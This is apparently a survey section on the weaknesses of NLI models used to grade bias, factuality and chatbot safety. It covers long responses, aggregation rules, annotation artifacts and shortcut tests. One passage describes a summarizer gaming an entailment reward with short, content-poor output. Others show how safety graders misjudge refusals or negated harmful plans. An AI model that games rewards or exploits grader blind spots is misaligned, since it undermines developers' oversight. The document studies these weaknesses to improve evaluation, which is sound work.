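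Felkner and colleagues conclude that NLI shouldn't replace token probabilities for measuring bias, and recommend E − N or E − N − ½C to anyone who needs an NLI score. Their main reason is that these two scores agree best with token probabilities, but the correlations are too small to make this a strong reason. The fine-tuning adds further uncertainty because the researchers trained each model only once, and because MNLI has equal numbers of the three labels, whereas the right answer in WinoQueer-NLI is always neutral.

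### Confidence is not strength of agreement

A conversion can also change what a score is supposed to mean. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked thirteen language models for their opinions on 62 political statements in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. An NLI model, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, gave each response a probability for strong agreement, agreement, disagreement and strong disagreement. The researchers multiplied the highest of the four probabilities by a fixed weight for its label (10, 5, −5 or −10, respectively). A response with a probability of 0.86 for strong disagreement therefore scored −8.6, which they interpreted as the strength of the opinion.

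Like an entailment score for harmfulness, the 0.86 is the probability of a label, not a measure of degree. "I mildly disagree with this" expresses a weak opinion very clearly, so the classifier might give "Disagree" a probability of 0.95, for a score of −4.75. A furious but roundabout response might get 0.45 for "Strongly Disagree", for a score of −4.5, and would then count as milder than the first.

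Nadeem and colleagues then used cutoffs to turn the scores back into the four answers and entered these on the Political Compass website, which calculates a political position. No cutoff can correct the order of the two responses above, because any cutoff that classifies −4.5 as strong disagreement also classifies −4.75 that way. Keeping the classifier's original top label would have avoided this error.

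Multiplying by confidence could also distort comparisons between languages. If the classifier is less confident on Balochi text than on Urdu text, its Balochi scores will be closer to zero. A language model that expresses the same strong opinion in both languages could then appear more moderate in Balochi only because the classifier works less well in that language. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's training may favour widely used languages and affect how it handles disagreement.

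To measure strength, an evaluator would need to have people rate how strongly a sample of responses agrees or disagrees, and then check whether the scores follow those ratings. Pairs of responses that express the same opinion, one clearly and one vaguely, would be especially useful, because a valid measure of strength should give both similar scores.

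## Grading long responses

Most NLI training pairs contain a sentence or two on each side, but a chatbot's answer can run to several pages. Five things can go wrong with a long answer, and remedies for some of them make others worse. Part of the text may not fit into the model. The model may have been trained on few long premises. The evidence may be spread across several sentences, none of which proves anything alone. Splitting the text may separate a word such as "it" from the text that shows what it refers to. The rule that combines many scores into one can obscure a violation or produce a false one.

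### Text beyond the input limit

BERT, RoBERTa and similar encoders take at most 512 tokens, roughly 380 English words, for the premise and hypothesis together. Grading software often drops the excess without a warning or any sign in the score. When the response is the premise, the missing part is usually its ending. If a 900-word answer opens with "I can't help with that" but gives the requested instructions in its second half, the grader may label it a refusal.

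When an NLI model grades a long conversation, the beginning may not fit in its input window. *SKG-Eval* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating dialogue, points out that the model can then miss a contradiction with an earlier claim.

The much larger windows of newer encoders solve only the problem of missing text. In *Polish ModernBERT*, Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) introduced Polish encoders with windows of up to about 8,000 tokens and tested them on long-document tasks, which included checking the accuracy of literary plot summaries. Their smaller long-window model averaged 77.2 on these tasks, compared with 67.5 for a Polish RoBERTa model of similar size. Both models had equally long windows, so the difference must come from their design or training.

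### Models that learned from short premises

Premises in MNLI average 22 words, while the articles in FactCC's test data average 546. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) tested whether longer training examples would help. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI, either alone or with 100,000 examples from another dataset, then used it to find errors in news summaries. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks, where always choosing the more common label would score about 50.

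| Training data | Article text given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Up to 128 tokens | 57.1 |
| MNLI | Up to 512 tokens | 51.4 |
| MNLI | One sentence at a time | 66.6 |
| MNLI and ANLI | Up to 512 tokens | 53.2 |
| MNLI and DocNLI | Up to 512 tokens | 55.4 |
| MNLI and FactCC | Up to 512 tokens | 69.0 |
| MNLI and Falsesum | Up to 512 tokens | 74.2 |

The MNLI model did worse when given more of the article. Adding ANLI or DocNLI, whose premises are longer, to its training data helped only a little. FactCC and Falsesum helped much more because their examples imitate the errors that summarizers make. Utama and colleagues conclude that the difference in length may not be the main problem, which weakens Laban and colleagues' argument that it is.

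*DocNLI* was the first large attempt to train NLI models on whole documents. Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) built its 942,000 training pairs from ANLI, a question-answering dataset and three collections of news summaries. They treated a human-written summary as entailed by its article, and made non-entailed summaries by replacing eight words, five names or dates, or a whole sentence. Some of the results were clumsy, such as a conference call scheduled "on 2025". A model can learn to reject text like this without learning to detect subtler errors in a fluent summary.

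DocNLI was more useful for other tasks. RoBERTa answered 86% of multiple-choice questions about short stories correctly after training on DocNLI, and 71% after training on MNLI. On DocNLI's own test set, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 61, compared with 20 for random guessing, and it did worse as hypotheses got longer. Longformer, a model with a larger window, scored 44, but Yin and colleagues used its smaller version and lacked the computing power to tune it fully, so this isn't good evidence against large windows. A successor, *R²F* (2022), adds a retrieval step to document-level NLI instead of relying on one reading of the whole text.

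A model that reads a whole response at once also gives only one score, so the evaluator can't tell which sentence caused it. DocNLI's documents are mostly news and Wikipedia articles, so training on them exposes a model to long premises but not to refusals or dangerous instructions.

### Splitting the text into sentences

Splitting text into sentences keeps each input close to the length of the training examples. SummaC splits both the source and the summary. A safety grader needs to split only the response and can then test each sentence against the same hypothesis.

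Splitting a response into sentences removes context. For example, the bullet point "Take a double dose to catch up" reads as dangerous advice when separated from its heading, "Myths about missed pills". Splitting can also hide harm. One sentence might tell the user to phone a woman and say he works for her bank, and another might tell him to ask for the code on her screen. Neither sentence fully describes the fraud, so both may get low scores for harm.

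In a conversation, a grader must also keep track of who said what. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) tested a DeBERTa model on statements about recorded phone calls. One caller, labelled A, said of somebody else, "he plays on MURPHY BROWN", and the model accepted the statement that A plays on the show. It also treated a hypothetical event as real. Most of the statements it wrongly accepted had the speakers or the tenses swapped. A grader with this weakness could attribute a user's opinion to the chatbot, even if the transcript labels every turn.

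Grading overlapping groups of three to five sentences preserves more of the context, but it doesn't help when the relevant heading or the other half of a plan is a page away.

### Retrieving likely evidence

When a source document is long, a program can first search it for the passages most likely to support a claim. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used this method on stories, legal judgments and sets of scientific papers, with sources averaging 386 to 575 sentences.

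For each summary sentence $s_j$, the program finds the $K$ source sentences that are most similar in meaning, according to a model that represents sentences as vectors. It then adds the $w$ sentences before and after each one to form a passage $d_{j,k}^{(w)}$. A metric $M$ scores the summary sentence against every passage, and the highest score counts:

$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} M\left(s_j, d_{j,k}^{(w)}\right)$$

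The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Lengthening the passages affected some metrics much more than others. On the legal texts, going from one sentence to five raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.64 for AlignScore, from 0.47 to 0.60 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and only from 0.36 to 0.39 for SummaC-ZS. AlignScore normally works with much larger chunks, so a single sentence may have given it too little context. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averaged 0.84 when it received the whole document.

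Mujahid and colleagues treat higher scores as improvements, which is reasonable because people wrote the summaries and most of the sentences are probably accurate. But they had no human labels for factual accuracy and no summaries known to be false. A metric that gave higher scores when it was given more text, whether or not the summary was accurate, would have produced the same results.

Retrieval fails when the search misses the evidence. Like SummaC, it also fails when two distant passages support a claim only in combination. Broad claims are especially likely to need evidence from distant passages. On the stories and legal texts, the metrics generally gave lower scores to summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source. On the scientific papers, several metrics gave such sentences higher scores, perhaps because different papers repeated the same finding.

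In safety grading, retrieval of sentences similar to "This response gives usable instructions for injuring people" could easily miss "Wait until he has fallen asleep." A chatbot's response is usually short enough to grade every sentence, so retrieval is more useful for long sources than for long responses.

### Seven edits to long summaries

Mujahid and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to edit the summaries in seven ways that should have preserved their accuracy. The edits were paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, substituting synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, rewriting statements as logically equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. A good metric should give nearly the same score before and after most of these edits. The table shows the average scores for the legal summaries. It leaves out the two vocabulary edits, which had smaller effects.

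| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

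The paraphrasing results are the strongest evidence of a problem. Paraphrasing the summaries lowered the average scores from AlignScore and SummaC-Conv by more than a quarter, even though an NLI model that compared the paraphrases with the original summaries detected contradictions in only 0.4% of the sentences.

The large drops after negation are harder to interpret. The same check labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the dataset, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a summary can keep its overall meaning even when individual sentences appear contradictory. But in their example, GPT-4o changed a sentence saying that certain neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics to say that they do not. A metric should give the changed sentence a lower score, so the lower scores from MiniCheck and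 UniEval may have been correct for many of the negated summaries.

Inserting a source sentence into a summary should raise the average score, because the source fully supports it. The legal summaries had about four sentences each, so adding one that scores near 1 would raise SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to about 0.50. The actual average was 0.48.

The sixth metric, BARTScore, shows why stability isn't enough. It scores a summary using the probability that a BART model would generate it from the source. On the stories, its average stayed between 0.02 and 0.07 after every edit, but its average for the original summaries was only 0.03. Because the experiment has no human labels, it can show that scores are inconsistent but not which metric is most accurate.

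### Decomposition into single claims

Decomposition rewrites a response as a list of facts. "She was born in Oslo and won the prize twice" becomes one claim about her birthplace and another about the prize, with her name in place of "she". The grader can then catch a sentence that is half true. A language model usually does the rewriting, and its mistakes affect the final score.

*VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 passages decomposed into claims. Eleven (9%) had problems: five slightly changed the meaning, three were incompletely split, two contained an unresolved reference, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting them changed the affected scores by only 0.07 on average. But a small average can include a few serious errors, and *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that a bad decomposition can lead to the wrong verdict even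 if every claim is graded correctly. For example, "She resigned because the audit failed" could be split into "She resigned" and "The audit failed", which might both be true even if she resigned for another reason.

A grader that checks claims separately also needs the right evidence for each one. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each claim. A general language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether the original rumours were true. Its macro F1 was 0.56 without decomposition, 0.59 when it received the annotators' verdicts with all the evidence repeated after every claim, and 0.63 when it received each claim with its own evidence and verdict. On another dataset, adding claims without verdicts or separate evidence reduced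 macro F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

The best result depended heavily on the human verdicts. Without them, claims with their own evidence gave an F1 of 0.55, slightly worse than no decomposition. When the model predicted the verdicts itself, F1 was 0.60. The benefit in practice is therefore probably smaller than the increase from 0.56 to 0.63. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that decomposition did not consistently improve results across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths.

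Decomposition has done better in methods that compare several answers from the same model. Bouchard and colleagues found that a relatively simple method, checking whether the other answers entail each claim, matched or beat more complicated ones on long responses. Detecting errors at the sentence level was harder.

Decomposition suits factual claims better than most alignment properties. "Send her the link tonight" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false, and a program that extracts facts might discard it. A list of facts may also lose the sarcasm or reluctance that shows what the author thinks.

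### Mean and maximum scores

After scoring the parts of a response, the evaluator has to combine the scores. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence response score 0.02 for harm and one scores 0.95, the mean is (9 × 0.02 + 0.95) / 10, or about 0.11, and the response would pass as harmless under a cutoff of 0.5. An evaluator who used the maximum, 0.95, would flag it.

The maximum is the better rule for this response, but it produces more false alarms as responses get longer. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of $n$ harmless sentences is

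$$1 - 0.98^n$$

For a 40-sentence response, that is about 55%. The table compares the two rules at several lengths.

| Sentences in the response | Harmless responses flagged by the maximum | Mean score with one harmful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.11 |
| 40 | 55% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.03 |

Scoring a response by the maximum or the mean of its sentence scores can make a difference in length look like a difference in safety. If one model writes ten-sentence answers and another writes forty-sentence ones, the maximum would make the second model appear about three times as harmful even if neither wrote anything harmful. The mean has the opposite bias, because adding harmless sentences around a harmful one lowers the score.

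Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A grader that reacts to the word "kill" may flag every paragraph of a response about computer processes and none of a response about gardening. When errors cluster like this, fewer than 55% of 40-sentence responses contain a false alarm, although the share can't fall below 2% if the rate per sentence stays the same.

Sung and colleagues provide a real example of the problem. When their model compared unsupported statements with a short excerpt chosen by annotators, it correctly rejected 63.6% of them at a cutoff of 0.9. When it searched the whole conversation and kept the highest score, it rejected only 39.7%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been correct, since another part of the conversation could have supported the statement. Raising the cutoff to 0.98 increased the rejection rate to 61.4%, but reduced the share of supported statements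 accepted from 92.2% to 85.0%.

A safety evaluator could choose the cutoff by testing the maximum rule on harmless responses of similar length. To flag only 5% of harmless 40-sentence responses, the false alarm rate per sentence would have to be about 0.13%, assuming independent errors. A cutoff that strict would probably miss some harmful sentences, so a lower cutoff with human review of flagged responses may be better.

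Researchers use versions of both rules to check facts. *HalluScan* (2026) averages the entailment probabilities of a response's claims and subtracts the result from 1. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, designed a much stricter method called HallDetect. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which gives up to 31 chunks of different sizes. The score of a claim $c$ is its highest entailment probability in any chunk $k$ minus its highest contradiction probability in any chunk:

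$$S(c) = \max_k p_E(k, c) - \max_k p_C(k, c)$$

The response's hallucination score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores. If any claim scores zero or less, the hallucination score is 1.

This rule is unstable for claims that the source doesn't mention, because both of their probabilities are close to zero. Suppose nine claims score 0.9 and the tenth scores 0.01. The hallucination score is 0.43, below the cutoff of 0.5. If the tenth claim scored −0.01 instead, it would jump to 1. A tiny difference between two nearly meaningless probabilities could therefore change the verdict on the whole response.

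On a set of news summaries, an NLI model that read each article and summary as a whole caught 52% of the summaries with errors, and 83% of the summaries it flagged had errors. HallDetect caught 96% to 100%, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues changed both the decomposition and the chunking, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They say the main weakness is that pronouns get separated from the names they refer to, which leads to false contradictions.

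The method did much worse on summaries of dialogue. Its best F1 score was 0.36, and more than three quarters of the summaries it flagged were accurate. All the other methods scored lower. The study used compressed language models from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current LLM judges.

### Dialogues and reasoning traces

A long dialogue can contain contradictions that aren't errors. If a user asks for a recipe for six people instead of four, the chatbot's new quantities should contradict its old ones. An NLI model that compares only the two answers can't distinguish this requested change from an error. *SKG-Eval* filters out changes that the user requested, and it stores earlier claims in a graph, which avoids the input limit.

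Scores can also be hard to compare across conversations. Sung and colleagues used a badly compressed language model to produce unreadable summaries of Spanish phone calls. SummaC-Conv gave these summaries an average score of 0.60, and gave normal summaries of Arabic calls 0.22. The researchers' own method, which extracts facts with GPT-4o and checks them against five-line chunks, gave the unreadable summaries 0.36 and the normal ones more than 0.9. However, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with people's judgments of accuracy, and those people agreed with each other on only 60% of the comparisons.

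Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, depend even more on context. A step such as "So the total is 340" may follow from earlier steps but not from the source document. A grader that compares it only with the source would reject a correct step. But if the premise includes the earlier steps, a false step can count as support for the next one.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proposes having the model cite passages for each reasoning step. A separate verifier labels each step as entailed, contradicted, absent from the context or unverifiable, and a program derives the answer using only the verified steps. The verifier also scores each step with the cited passages blacked out. If the entailment probability barely changes, the citation contributed little to the verdict. An evaluator could run the same test with an NLI model, but published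 accuracy figures for NLI models on reasoning traces are hard to find.

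## Testing whether the grader relies on shortcuts

An NLI model can choose the right label without properly comparing the two texts. The people who wrote its training data left clues to the labels, and a model that learned those clues may use them when it grades summaries or chatbot responses.

### Clues in the hypotheses

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that many of the workers who wrote hypotheses for SNLI and MNLI relied on a few simple strategies. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis left out most of the details and kept only that at least three people were on a loading dock. The neutral one added a motive, that the woman was helping to provide for her family, and the contradiction added the word "not". The patterns these strategies leave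 in a dataset are called annotation artifacts.

Single words in a hypothesis can reveal its label. In SNLI, "outdoors" and "animal" suggest entailment, "tall" and "sad" suggest neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" suggest contradiction. "Cat" also suggests contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions to annotators may have encouraged some of these word choices, since their example of an entailed hypothesis described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors". Length also helps predict the label, since about half of the hypotheses with five tokens or fewer are entailed and about half of those with at least 12 are neutral.

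To measure the effect, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which gets 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. It scored 67% on SNLI and 54% on MNLI.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows its accuracy on five of the ten.

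| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers rewritten as statements | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | Rules that altered existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| SPR | Templates filled in automatically | 65.4 | 86.6 |

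The gains were largest on SNLI, but the problem also occurs in SPR, even though its hypotheses come from templates. General knowledge probably helps a model label hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing," because a judge is more likely than a building to be aware of anything.

These results show that the clues exist, but not whether full NLI models use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test sets into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93% on SNLI's easy pairs and 73% on its hard ones. On MNLI it scored 88% and 64%. The gap suggests that the models used the clues, although the hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons.

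Deleting the easy pairs from the training data can replace one shortcut with another. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in entailed and neutral hypotheses and become a clue to those labels instead.

### Shared words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models use another shortcut, one that depends on both texts. The models would treat a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, in which this rule gives the wrong answer half the time. A model that follows the rule would conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor, and from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

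McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, on HANS. All four answered "entailment" for nearly every pair. Where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT correctly labeled 49% of the pairs with "if" and similar words, but 0% of those that swapped the subject and object. On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers' errors were spread evenly over the two labels, so they were probably not using the same rule as the models.

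Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. Among its pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailed and only 261 are not. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs similar to those in HANS, about 8% of MNLI's size, most of the models did very well on the test. But the improvement did not always extend to new sentence types. When the added data included passive sentences only in pairs that were not entailed, BERT labeled every entailed passive in the test as not entailed. It seems to have learned to treat the passive as a sign of non-entailment.

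### What newer training data fixed

ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model, removed many of the old clues. Nie and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds of ANLI, no better than guessing. A hypothesis-only model that also trained on ANLI did better, so the new dataset has clues of its own:

| Information given to RoBERTa | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
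|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Premise and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

In the last two rounds, including the premise raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test pairs, which is plausible because every pair had fooled a model. Even so, 49% accuracy on round 2 is weak evidence that a model is comparing the premise with the hypothesis.

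Training on ANLI also failed to fix two known weaknesses, sensitivity to word overlap and to negation. One stress test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which reduces its word overlap with the premise but doesn't change the correct label. RoBERTa scored about 67% on this test without ANLI and slightly less with it. On a similar test of negation, it scored 62% both times. Accuracy did improve on antonyms, by about five points, and on numerical reasoning, from 62% to 81%.

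The most recent evidence on MNLI comes from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which used a language model to propose possible clues and kept ten that were statistically associated with a label. GPT-4o then edited sentence pairs to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label. If a model's probability for the associated label fell, the researchers concluded that the model had been using the pattern. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points, and removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8.

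These figures may overstate the effect of each pattern, because an edit that removes one often changes others. Both models were the small versions, trained only on MNLI, so a larger model with more varied training could be less affected. RoBERTa was already more accurate than BERT on HANS, at 74% compared with 52%. The best repair Ravuru and Srivastava tried raised RoBERTa's score to 79% and BERT's to 65%.

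Replacing human writers with language models can make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as SNLI's workers. BERT classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate, compared with 72% on the human-written version. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually for contradictions.

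These were older models and the researchers did not filter the output, so a more careful procedure should do better. For example, MiniCheck's paired examples have the same claim but different labels, so a grader can't predict the label from the claim alone.

### Factuality scores and harmless edits

In summary checking, every summary is a new hypothesis, so its wording can directly affect its score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics for signs of this effect, including SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

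They trained a small neural network to predict human judgments of accuracy from surface features, such as how many word pairs and names the summary shared with the source, how similar their sentences were, and how much shorter the summary was. They then labelled summaries easy if the network's prediction was correct with high confidence and hard if it was wrong with high confidence. Every metric did worse on the hard summaries, with especially sharp drops for SummaC-Conv and QuestEval, the question-answering metric.

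This result suggests that the metrics use surface features, but it probably exaggerates how much. A confident prediction can also count as wrong because the human label is wrong, as *TRUE* found for many of the apparent errors it re-examined. The hard group therefore probably contains a disproportionate number of wrong labels, which would lower every metric's score.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence of shortcuts. Ramprasad and Wallace took inaccurate summaries that people had corrected with small edits, and compared the effect of each correction with the effect of edits that should not have changed accuracy (Mujahid and colleagues later tried similar edits on long documents). Correcting the errors did not raise SummaC-Conv's scores. For most of the metrics, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to an inaccurate summary raised the score about as much as correcting it, or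 more. Adding a supported sentence should raise an average of sentence scores, but the summary still contained its original error.

The researchers also looked for phrases common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document discusses". Although this fragment summarizes nothing, on its own it scored more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summaries under SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a fourth metric, UniEval. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, and so did adding a sentence claiming that the summary was accurate. These increases were often larger than the increase from using a more capable summarizer.

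The next table shows three of the examples that Ramprasad and Wallace selected to illustrate the problem. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Metric | With the phrase added | Original summary | Phrase alone | Average of summary and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| AlignScore | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

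MiniCheck's combined score equals the average, so the problem in that example is the empty phrase's high score. For the other two metrics, the phrase raised the score by more than averaging can explain.

GPT-4o-mini was much less affected by harmless edits and stock phrases, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contained a deliberate falsehood, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases. With accurate sources, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2%.

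### Entailment as a training reward

A grader's shortcuts matter more when developers train a model to score well on it. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an 11-billion-parameter NLI model trained on ANLI to reward a summarizer of BBC articles. The reward for a summary $y$ of article $x$ was, in simplified form,

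$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\log p_E(x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_E$ is the entailment probability, $\pi$ is the summarizer in training and $\pi_0$ is the original summarizer. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for moving too far from $\pi_0$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the summarizer might learn to write something trivial that the article certainly entails.

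Three people rated each of 100 summaries. The table compares the original summarizer with the version that had the weaker penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$). The human ratings are percentages of positive answers.

| Measure | Original | Trained on entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article, by human rating | 27.3 | 56.6 |
| Contains the important information, by human rating | 61.6 | 78.0 |
| Concise, by human rating | 35.0 | 61.0 |
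| Entailed, according to the NLI model | 63.9 | 94.7 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| Share of summary words found in the article | 68.9 | 75.0 |

The human ratings are good evidence that the reward improved the summaries. The summarizer didn't learn to copy whole passages, since the average length of the copied stretches rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 on the researchers' measure. However, the summaries became about 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict had changed during training, and in 27 of them the model had left out a detail, such as a time or place. Leaving out a doubtful detail makes a summary more accurate, and the raters evidently didn't mind the omissions.

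The NLI model greatly overestimated how many summaries were supported, both before and after training, but its estimate of the improvement, 31 percentage points, was close to the raters' 29. The raters were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation, which explains part of the gap between the model's scores and theirs. But most of the remaining errors were names, numbers or job titles that the article didn't mention, and the NLI model had accepted most of the summaries containing them. It may have relied on facts it had learned elsewhere.

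The smallest summarizer, with 220 million parameters, did worse. It learned to write summaries about half as long as the reference summaries. This raised the reward, but the summaries left out much of the content. An evaluator who looked only at the entailment score would have seen steady improvement.

### Fixed templates in safety grading

A safety grader usually tests every response against the same hypothesis, so clues in the hypothesis should do less damage than they do in summary checking. This is an argument and not an experimental result. Suppose the wording of hypothesis $h$ shifts the log-odds of entailment by a constant $b_h$, whatever the response $r$ contains:

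$$\log\frac{p_E}{1-p_E} = g(r,h) + b_h$$

The term $g(r,h)$ stands for everything that depends on the response. A pure hypothesis effect distorts verdicts without changing the ranking of responses. For example, if $b_h$ is −1, scores of 0.70 and 0.50 become 0.46 and 0.27. The first response still ranks above the second, but it no longer passes a cutoff of 0.5.

It also distorts comparisons between properties. If "no" pushes the model towards contradiction, "This response contains no insults" will score lower than it should, while "This response is polite" may not. A chatbot could then appear to be polite more often than it is free of insults.

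The argument assumes that the hypothesis affects every response equally. An NLI model processes the hypothesis and response together, so a word in the hypothesis might matter more with some responses than with others. The wording could also shift the neutral and contradiction logits by different amounts, which can change the ranking by $p_E$ even if each shift is the same for every response.

Clues in the response can change rankings because they differ from one response to the next. "I won't give instructions for injuring people" shares most of its words with the hypothesis "This response gives instructions for injuring people." A grader that relies on shared words would score this refusal as more harmful than real instructions that use different words. A grader that relies on negation could make the opposite mistake and score "Don't wait until he wakes up" as less harmful because it contains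 "don't", even when it is part of a plan to hurt someone.

Ravuru and Srivastava found strong effects of this kind in classifiers trained to detect toxic comments. Removing religious terms from comments lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 43 percentage points. The edits often removed several clues at once, so religious terms alone probably had a smaller effect. The classifiers used the same BERT and RoBERTa encoders as many NLI graders, but they were not NLI models themselves. In a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, Ravuru and Srivastava also found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the label on safety prompts.

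Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of template-based grading in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*. They trained BERT on MNLI five times with different settings and random starting points. The five models' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 90.0% to 90.8%, but their accuracy at sorting questions by topic ranged from 27% to 50%. An evaluator choosing among them by MNLI accuracy would have had almost no indication of which would classify well.

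Ma and colleagues also tested a BERT model with no NLI training, trained only to predict whether one passage follows another. It beat every NLI model they tested on question topics and on sentiment. This suggests that general associations between words can account for much of a model's accuracy in zero-shot classification. Shuffling the input words also supports this explanation, since it slightly raised the MNLI model's accuracy on news topics and lowered it by 6 points on sentiment. A topic classifier can reasonably ignore word order, but a grader of refusals can't, because "I can help, not that you asked" and "I can not help" differ mainly in word order.

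Reducing a model's reliance on shared words didn't consistently make it a better classifier. Three standard methods raised accuracy on HANS from 53% to between 65% and 67%, but they lowered accuracy on both topic datasets and raised it on sentiment by only one to six points. *LIME* (2022) reports that self-training, in which a model trains further on its own predictions for the target texts, greatly reduces the instability. But if a grader mistakes quoted abuse for abuse, the predictions it trains on will contain the same error.

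These classification results don't show whether a fixed template mostly shifts the scores or also changes the rankings. One test would be to score the same labelled responses with several template wordings and compare the ROC AUCs. If changing the wording changed the verdicts at a cutoff of 0.5 but left the ROC AUC the same and the ranking of responses nearly the same, the argument would hold for that grader.

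### A test procedure

An evaluator can check for shortcuts with about 100 responses, half of which clearly have the property. The evaluator first replaces each response with a blank, and then with unrelated harmless text, such as a bread recipe. The resulting scores show how much the hypothesis contributes by itself. The unrelated texts are more informative because the model's training data probably included no blank premises.

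To test a groundedness grader, the evaluator should pair each claim with an unrelated source. If the scores still separate the claims that were supported by their original sources from those that weren't, the grader is relying on the wording of the claims.

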